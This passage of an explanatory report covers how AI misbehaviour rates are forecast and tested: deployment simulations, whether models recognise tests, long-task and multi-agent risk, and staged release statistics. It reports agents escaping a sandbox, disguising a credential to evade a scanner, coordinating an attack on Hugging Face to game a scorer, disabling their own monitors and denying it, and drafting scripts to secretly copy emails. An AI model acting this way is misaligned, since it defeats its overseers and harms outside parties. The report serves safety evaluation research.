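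Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some failures are hundreds of times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 published pairs for GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

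Predicting changes is a better test. Thirteen of the changes in disallowed content were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so for seven (54%). When the team included categories without challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on how the team counted ties. None of the four models produced extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so the prompts predicted no change in that category three times, and the team counted each as a miss. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times. The ties still reveal a weakness of fixed prompt sets, because extremist content became more than five times as common in real use between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and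 the prompts did not detect the increase.

For exact rates, the simulation showed no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but any forecast has an advantage over "no change" in categories that changed, and a developer can't identify them before release.

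The test is also not very informative about rare failures. Its score measures how surprising the actual counts are under each forecast, so common failures dominate it. Fabricated facts affected the comparison about 70 times as much as extremist content did. A method could forecast the rarest failures much better and still score worse overall.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations after the release. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated environment. The team then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies in the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the effect of using old conversations.

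The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They say they have since fixed it, but nobody has yet published a comparison of the corrected system's forecasts with a later release. A developer could look for such problems in advance by simulating the model already in use and checking the results against how it has behaved in real conversations.

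The rates change over time, so even a perfect simulation would not forecast a single fixed rate. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but it suggests using the most recent conversations available.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

Williams and colleagues also measured how much the simulated conversations look like tests. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the kind of conventional test, it classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests mostly had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a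 file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

In the worst case, a model never fails in a test it recognises, so only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about its failure rate. A million clean results from conventional tests with a recognition rate of 98.9% would then give an upper bound of about one failure in 3,700 uses. With a recognition rate of 100%, they would give no bound at all. A million clean simulated replies would give an upper bound of roughly 3 in a million, the usual figure for a million clean results.

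The team also monitored the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while replying. Explicit suspicion of an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight in general, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rates for all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

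This experiment used an easy case, since GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that contain an older model's replies, which it might notice. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the original model still affected how test-like a conversation looked after they replaced up to nine of its final messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI does, but their result suggests that replacing the last reply doesn't remove every trace of the older model.

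### Simulated tools

Conversations in which the model acts as well as talks are harder to replay. If a user asked an agent to fix a program last month, the files and websites involved may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The imitating model had access to the tool responses from the original task, a copy of the code from that date, a way to look up past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. To check the realism, the team showed a version of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none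 of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The team also used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, but the paper doesn't compare those forecasts with what happened. If a discriminator does no better than guessing, that shows only that this particular model couldn't tell simulated runs from real ones. The record of the original task helps less when the new model takes different steps, which is when a new kind of failure seems most likely.

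### Public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Choosing the better of two models from the WildChat forecasts gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

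In a companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates, with 95% of forecasts within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. The method was much less accurate for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages.

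Sheahan and Carroll then ranked models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for finding severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. The other, which Sheahan and Carroll call more cautious, is that common faults largely determine Petri's overall scores too. If so, a good overall score in a test designed for severe failures may be only weak evidence that a model avoids them.

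### Rare failures and new abilities

A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and even if it did appear, somebody would have to notice it. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and they found none when they audited roughly 700,000 real conversations. They chose that threshold because a failure at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed they would catch anything that occurred at least ten times. By the same standard, ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would take about 200 million conversations.

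The assumption about the audit has little support so far. The only new misbehaviour the team knows of in these releases is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team later showed that the audit would have found it before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and the same audit may still miss a failure that appears ten times in 700,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to choose which conversations to replay. This could help with rare failures in the kinds of conversation people already have, but not with failures that depend on new abilities. Suppose a new model can make payments from a user's bank account for the first time. In the old conversations, nobody asked for a payment and no model could make one, so even a million replays would not test for mistaken payments. Adding the payment tool to the replays would not solve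 this, because the requests would still come from users who didn't have it. For such failures, developers still need adversarial testing and scenarios written for the purpose.

The sample also excludes businesses on ChatGPT's enterprise plan, software that calls OpenAI's models directly, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more likely to choose temporary chats or withhold their data, so the forecasts may underestimate deliberate misuse.

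### Forecasts fixed before release

A developer that vouches for its tests only after a release can choose which tests to mention. Recording the forecasts and scoring rules in advance removes that choice. OpenAI's team registered theirs on a public website, and the history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how much registration can reveal. The last two columns give the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

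| Version | Date | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from an improved simulation | 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, two errors in the alternatives corrected | After the team saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues replaced their first forecasts after GPT-5.4 was already in use, but they say none of them looked at the results until 21 April. They then found two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. One was a copying error that put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They published all three versions and say the final comparison with the challenging prompts doesn't count as confirmation, because they corrected it after seeing the results. Without the earlier versions, readers would have seen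 only p = 0.047 and might have taken it for a successful prediction.

Williams and colleagues write that they registered the first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the launch on 5 March. The paper's measurement period began on 12 March, seven days after the release, which also points to 5 March. The first forecasts still came before the period they were about, so the discrepancy probably made no difference to the results. But outsiders should be able to check whether forecasts were fixed before release, and here they can do so only because the dates are public.

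Outsiders can check much less about the rest of the study. OpenAI developed the method, ran the models, supplied the conversations, wrote the grader's instructions and counted the failures. The results may still be right, and OpenAI published some that were unflattering, but nobody outside the company can draw a new sample or regrade the replies. The grader matters most because it produced the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If it missed half of all failures before and after release, the forecasts could match the measured rates perfectly while both were half the true rate. An independent auditor could test for this by separately grading a random sample of the real conversations.

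Advance forecasts are also harder to test when failures are very rare. The forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies was easy to refute because about 700,000 real conversations contained hundreds of cases. If OpenAI had forecast that some catastrophic failure would never occur, and the true rate had been one in ten million, the same sample would have had only a 7% chance of containing a case.

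## Testing long tasks and many agents

Most of the tests described so far grade one reply at a time, but an agent may take thousands of steps on a single task. If each step independently has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, a ten-step task fails 0.1% of the time and a 5,000-step task fails 39% of the time. Keeping the longer task's risk below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 500,000 per step.

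By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes about 1.5 million clean steps. If real steps were independent, it wouldn't matter whether these came from 300 tasks of 5,000 steps or from 150,000 tasks of ten. But short tests can't show how the risk changes during a task, or how it varies between tasks. All three agents in this table fail in about 0.1% of ten-step tasks:

| Agent | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
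|---|---|---|---|
| Every step carries a risk of one in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| The risk starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every 1,000 steps | 0.1% | 9.5% | 96% |
| One task in 100 carries a risk of 1% per step, the rest carry none | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

Assuming that failures are independent can therefore overstate or understate the risk of long tasks. If failures cluster in a few unsuitable tasks, long tasks are much safer than calculated. The agent whose risk grows during a task is more worrying, and there are several reasons to think real agents sometimes resemble it.

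### How risk builds up during a task

An agent can lose track of its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. The coding agent that deleted a customer database after 300 steps is a hypothetical example of this problem.

Mistakes also build on each other. An agent that takes the real database for a test copy at step 20 may act on that belief for the next 2,000 steps, each of which would be sensible if the belief were true. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites a related finding by Laban and colleagues that models' performance fell by an average of 39% when a task's instructions arrived over several turns. This figure measures task performance, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

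Persistence gives a model more attempts. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success, a model that tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through, compared with 1% for a model that gives up after one attempt. Persistence can also make a model hard to stop. During a test by AISI in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real person into approving malicious code. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic later found it very difficult to turn the model away from this attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people.

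A sequence of steps can produce a forbidden result even if each step is acceptable. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records, compress files and upload them to a website. A grader that checks each step separately would pass all three, even if together they made the customers' data public.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's article, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring and saw failures that its existing tests had missed.

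In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to publish them on a public website. Its sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness and published the results. Earlier models had given up at this point. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no breach. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

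In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked one of its actions because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and the scanner no longer recognised it. The model stated openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Anyone who read the whole trajectory would have seen that something was wrong, but the scanner only checked individual actions.

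OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs. It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then used the new safeguards while replaying "a small set" of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. After this test, it restored limited access.

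The replay is encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour when it repeated a task. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that timed out before it could run, but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The damage might have been small even if the command had run, but classing it as minor because nothing happened would repeat the mistake people made about near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

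OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access "several weeks ago". That claim is based on limited use and covers only what the monitor or a user noticed. If employees ran 500 long tasks in that time, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention would be 0.6% per task, or 1.2% if the monitor and users together noticed only half of the serious cases. Neither bound would be low enough to justify giving the model to millions of people.

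### Long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

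*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this decline in three open models. The tests used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier judged whether each reply was safe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

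The conversations continued after the first harmful reply, so the later figures partly reflect models continuing harmful behavior they had already started. Even so, at most 15% to 44% of the conversations can have been entirely safe, because a conversation with no harmful replies must have a safe 51st reply.

The simulated users didn't seem to become more aggressive, since the classifier rated more of their messages as safe as the conversations went on. The models' replies kept getting worse anyway. Salmani and Lewis think this means that the earlier conversation affects the replies, although a message that looks harmless may still pursue a harmful goal. The study used only two requests and one classifier, so it is better evidence that replies can get worse over a conversation than of how much worse they usually get.

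Real conversations show a similar effect. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Much as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, a model wrote the next reply at various points in each conversation. When the researchers added the 350 preceding messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

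After allowing for what the chatbot had already said, 100 more messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on flattery or on help with causing harm. The grader agreed with human judgements 77.9% of the time. Its mistakes would not explain the rise if they were the same at every length, but a grader may become less reliable as conversations get longer. The researchers had also chosen conversations in which chatbots behaved badly, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Very long and troubled conversations are presumably a small part of average traffic, which may be why Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns barely improved their forecasts.

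A model can also change without pressure from a user. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports large shifts in GPT-5's stated beliefs and behaviour after debate and persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet was more prone to gradual shifts as it read and did research. An agent that has spent a day reading documents might therefore behave differently than it did in a short test beforehand.

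According to The Decoder, OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer and more difficult conversations. Even if so, up to one case in 20 could still go wrong. In Moore and colleagues' main test, which used histories of up to 20 messages, the newer GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant replies. The two tests used different conversations and criteria, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a reliability figure depends on what the testers counted.

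### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face together. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. (OpenAI's July article doesn't say whether the main model involved was the long-running model it described.)

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store and discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined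 the attack.

Much of this activity began with impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted messages.

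The agents then worked together to trick the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them joined in, although the agents recognised that it was outside their task. They did not need to do any of this, because they had worked out how to produce the correct answers days earlier. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

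Tests of single agents could have revealed some of the behaviors involved, such as cheating when a task is impossible or looking for ways out of the sandbox. OpenAI's later analysis found that such probing had increased during training. But these tests could not have shown whether agents would find each other, how quickly a bad idea would spread between them, or what they could do as a group.

For example, an agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer handles that answer. Before submitting, agents on the board left scripts that would later send this information to the others. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might help the rest. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others.

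METR thinks that even a very long-lived agent would probably not have reached some of these results alone, but says this is hard to establish without further experiments. It also says some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The agents had found no general way to trick the scorer by the end of the period METR studied.

The number of agents running at once can matter as much as the behaviour of each. Suppose one agent in 10,000 leaves a message where others can find it. A test with 100 agents has a 1% chance of including at least one that does, while a run with 20,000 has an 86% chance. A single message may draw in hundreds of agents. The real rate was probably higher than one in 10,000, because agents had started another board about five hours before the main one.

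A tester could show a single agent a forged version of the message board and see whether it obeyed the messages. This could measure how willing agents are to join an attack, but not what a thousand of them would achieve if they joined. The test is also possible only if someone has already thought of the message board.

### Building a test for long tasks

OpenAI concluded from its July experience that a test should match the mix and length of tasks in real use. If one customer task in 20 lasts longer than eight hours, a test made up of ten-minute tasks leaves out the tasks where the risk may be highest. Testers can oversample long tasks to learn more about them if they correct for this when estimating the overall failure rate.

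The agent also needs tools that respond as real ones do, but giving it real tools can be dangerous. In AISI's test of Mythos 5 and other models, agents had live internet access, and one used it to contact real people and submit malicious code to a real software project. A human reviewer rejected the code. Simulated tools avoid such harm, but a longer run gives the model more chances to notice that its surroundings are fake.

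Testers should run each task many times. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that AISI ran this evaluation 122 times across seven models, and that agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of the runs. If every run carried the same 8% risk, a single run would have missed the behaviour 92% of the time, and testers would have needed about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. But the risk differed between models, with Mythos 5 taking 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so testers need enough runs of each model.

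The grader should look at the whole trajectory. If it checks only the final result, it will miss an agent that publishes a customer's data and then finishes the job correctly. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of safety in conversations, avoids this with several measures, including whether any reply was unsafe, how bad the worst reply was, and the share of conversations still free of failures after each turn (a survival curve).

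A survival curve is also useful when tasks differ in length. Suppose that 100 runs start, five fail during the first hour, and 20 others finish at the end of it. That leaves 75, of which six fail during the second hour. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard way to calculate such a curve, multiplies the shares that survived each hour:

95/100 × 69/75 = 87.4%

Counting 11 failures in 100 runs would give a survival rate of 89%, because it treats the 20 short runs as having survived a second hour they never ran. The estimate assumes that those runs would have faced the same risk in the second hour as the runs that continued. This may be wrong if easy tasks finish early.

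Long transcripts also make failures harder to spot. In *LongGuard* (2026), researchers hid unsafe content in increasing amounts of harmless text and measured how often safety classifiers found it. The average detection rate fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the researchers repeated the unsafe content so that the longer texts contained more of it, the rate was still about 68% at 32,000 tokens, so most of the decline came from dilution. If a grader catches only a quarter of failures, 100 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 12% instead of 3%.

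Testers can divide a transcript into short pieces and grade each one, but they may then miss a forbidden result produced by steps that are each acceptable. A sensible grader would assess both the pieces and the whole transcript, and would also compare the files, accounts and outgoing messages before and after the run. The grader needs records that the agent can't alter. METR found faked commands or outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. The fakes all seemed to be small trials, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

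### What long tests cost

To support a claim that an agent fails on at most 1% of tasks, a developer needs about 300 runs without a failure. If each run takes 16 hours, the total is 4,800 hours of agent time. Running 300 copies at once would finish the work within a day, but somebody still has to grade it. A person who could review an hour of an agent's work in six minutes would need 480 hours, or 12 working weeks.

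Suitable tasks are also scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite for measuring how long a task models can complete would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. The suite measures ability, not safety, but safety testers face the same shortage because long tasks are slow to write and check. If an agent behaved well on five independently chosen tasks, the upper bound on its misbehavior rate on such tasks would still be 45%. By repeating the same five tasks, testers would learn more about how the agent's behavior on them varies by chance, but nothing about its behavior on other tasks.

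Long conversations also raise privacy problems. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages at a time, partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer histories. They did not release the longer material, so other researchers can't repeat that part of the study with the same data.

Tests with many agents are even more expensive, because each group counts as only one trial. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate what amounts to one trial. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. Agents running the same model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

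Showing that such a group failure happens in fewer than 1% of large runs would take about 300 runs without one. If each run needed as much analysis as the July incident, the analysis alone would cost $120 million. Routine grading should be cheaper than an investigation, but a developer is still unlikely to get a useful upper bound on the failure rate this way. A few runs with many agents can still reveal common failures.

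The barriers that are supposed to keep agents apart are easier to test. A tester can leave a message from one sandbox and check whether an agent in another can read it. If the agent can read it, the two are not isolated, but if it can't, they may still be able to communicate by routes the tester didn't try.

### Tests built from past incidents

OpenAI says that when its models improved on the tests based on real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. If several failures have the same cause, such as forgetting instructions, a test based on one of them may help prevent the others. Another advantage of these tests is that the failures in them are known to be possible.

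In the Hugging Face incident, fixing known problems did not prevent new ones. Agents first left messages for each other in OpenAI's software store in May. After their activity caused an outage in early July, the security team blocked a known route to administrator access and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way to communicate and to reach the internet, which a test of only the earlier routes would have missed.

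Developers also have to recognise an incident before they can learn from it. An OpenAI team had seen some of the message board activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to the outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant. The public record of another company's incident may contain too little to build a test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting systems rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive details such as the agent's reasoning and browser history.

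New kinds of failure kept appearing after July. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team, after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat system. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. A monitor that reads whole trajectories can't help if an agent switches it off. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

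A fix for one failure may contribute to another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After its context (the material it was working from) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour may have come from training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

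These cases show that OpenAI's tests were incomplete. They don't show that tests built from incidents are useless, because the failures such tests prevent don't make the news. It would be fairer to build tests only from incidents before a certain date and count how many later incidents they would have caught. OpenAI's retrospective analysis of the Hugging Face incident doesn't do this. The company used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors, then used the improved monitors to find earlier warning signs in training. The monitors it had at the time might have missed those signs.

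Developers can also use a record of incidents to estimate roughly the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If a developer has recorded 20 incidents and eight of them were the only one of their kind, the estimate is 40%. It depends on how finely the developer divides incidents into kinds, and it assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. Developers most need the estimate when they release a new model, but it is probably too low then if the model has greater persistence or new tools, because these break that assumption.

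## Staged release

Some failures will first appear when people use a system, however well the developer tests it. Staged release is meant to limit the damage they do. The developer gives the system to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access only if the results meet a standard set in advance.

For the coding agent in the earlier examples, the plan might be:

1. Give the agent to 200 customers for at most 10,000 tasks, and back up their files every day.
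2. Announce in advance what would stop the release. For example, one deletion outside a project pauses it, and any attempt to hide a deletion ends it.
3. Compare each customer's files before and after every task.
4. Wait until a failure would probably have come to light.
5. Widen access, hold it at the same level, narrow it, or withdraw the agent.

Developers can easily neglect to wait for failures to come to light before expanding a release, because AI systems build up exposure so quickly. The agent might finish its 10,000 tasks in an afternoon, but a customer may not notice that a file is missing until the following week. If use doubles every day and failures take three days to come to light, use will be eight times as high when the developer hears about the first failure as it was when the failure happened.

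### How large each step should be

Under the earlier formula with a uniform prior, a system that has completed n uses without a failure has about a 50% chance of completing the next n without one, and about a 9% chance of completing the next 10n. If a developer wants a 90% chance of getting through each step without a failure, each step can add only about one ninth as many uses as the system has already had.

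At that pace, going from a million clean tests to a billion clean uses takes 66 steps, each with a 90% chance of passing without a failure. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.9^66, or about 0.1%, the same as for a single jump to a billion. This is true of any schedule, because the chances for the separate steps multiply to give the chance for the whole. Releasing in steps therefore leaves the chance of a first failure unchanged and only lets the developer stop before there are many more.

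That can still be a large benefit. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, and the developer checks for failures at the end of each step and stops if there are any.

| Schedule | Steps to reach a million uses | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 uses, then ten times as many in each new step | 5 | 4.3 |
| 100 uses, then double the total at each step | 15 | 1.4 |

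Doubling the size of the release at each step causes fewer failures than increasing it tenfold, but it takes three times as many steps, and the reduction in failures may not justify ten more rounds of waiting. Better monitoring can prevent more failures than smaller steps do. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, the expected number of failures under the tenfold schedule rises from 4.3 to 43.

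### Confidence from early safe operation

The uniform prior is a harsh assumption when a system's makers have good reason to trust it. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini ask what a cautious observer with some prior confidence in a driverless car can conclude. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how they combine staged deployment with conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the worst prior that fits an expert's stated belief. Each stage needs a high enough chance of passing without a failure, and safe operation during that stage raises the chance for later ones.

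A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose an expert has confidence θ that the system will never cause the failure in question, and no opinion about how often it fails otherwise. Let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through n uses without a failure. After n clean uses, the chance that the next kn are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)x^(k+1)] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

The worst case is the value of x that minimizes this. At that value, the system fails rarely enough to have had a fair chance of passing so far, but often enough that it is likely to fail soon.

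| Prior belief | Next n uses clean | Next 10n | Next 100n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% sure that it never fails | at least 83% | at least 60% | at least 52% |
| 90% sure that it never fails | at least 97% | at least 93% | at least 90% |

The expert's 90% sets a minimum for every figure in the last row, so the developer can widen access quickly. But that 90% didn't come from operating the system. If it came from misplaced trust in a similar product, every figure in the row is unjustified.

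An expert might be 90% sure that a large language model's failure rate is at most one in a billion uses, and be sure of nothing more about that rate. Before the model has been used, the chance of no failure is then at least about 90% over the first million uses, but the guaranteed minimum drops to 33% over the first billion. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's method therefore applies to a limited future period, which the developer has to choose in advance. It supports a decision about next month's release to 10,000 people much better than one about ten years of use by everyone.

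### After a fix or an update

After a failure during a staged release, the developer usually makes a fix and then has to decide how much more failure-free operation to require. Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that restarting the original test from scratch can be too lenient.

For example, to show with 99% confidence that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the software must handle 4,602 demands in a row without a failure. A system that fails at a rate of exactly once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing that test. If engineers kept repeating the test after fixes that didn't reduce the failure rate, the system would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 70 attempts.

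The remedy is to keep counting the failures. The software needs 6,635 demands in total if it has failed once, whenever that failure occurred, and 8,402 if it has failed twice. A single failure on the 1,000th demand therefore means another 5,635 clean demands after the fix, which is more than the original test required, while one on the 4,602nd means only another 2,033.

Littlewood and Wright dislike that leniency towards late failures. They prefer to set a requirement for future operation, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed. This also takes 4,602 clean demands at first, but every failure makes the next test longer. One failure raises the total to 9,229, so even software that failed on the last demand of the original test would have to pass another 4,627.

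Their result can also set the steps of a release. After j failures in n uses, for large n, the chance that the next m uses go well is approximately

[n / (n + m)]^(j+1)

After a million uses without a failure, the chance that the next million will also have no failures is 50%. If one of the first million failed, the chance is 25%, and it returns to 50% after about 2.4 million uses in total with no further failures.

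The formula doesn't count the fix as an improvement. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. They admit that their model is too optimistic in one respect, since a bad fix could introduce a fault that makes the system far less reliable. They consider this difficult to model and don't attempt it.

The omission is more serious when a developer retrains a language model, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fix. A cautious developer could count the old version's failures against the new version and ignore the old version's failure-free uses. In the reactor example, this is equivalent to the new version failing on its first demand, so it would need another 6,634 demands without a failure.

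Each update makes a system's past record weaker evidence about its current version, even when nothing has gone wrong. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on when evidence from before a change can support claims about the changed system. They assume some reason to expect an improvement. For example, suppose a developer is 90% sure that an update didn't raise the failure rate, whatever that rate was. If the old version had a million uses without a failure and a 91% chance of getting through another 100,000, the new version has at least a 0.9 × 91% = 82% chance of getting through 100,000.

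### Drugs after approval

Medicine has relied on staged exposure for decades. A new drug typically goes to dozens of people, then hundreds, then a few thousand, and regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approving it. The diabetes drug troglitazone, which Warner-Lambert sold in the United States as Rezulin, shows why they need those reports.

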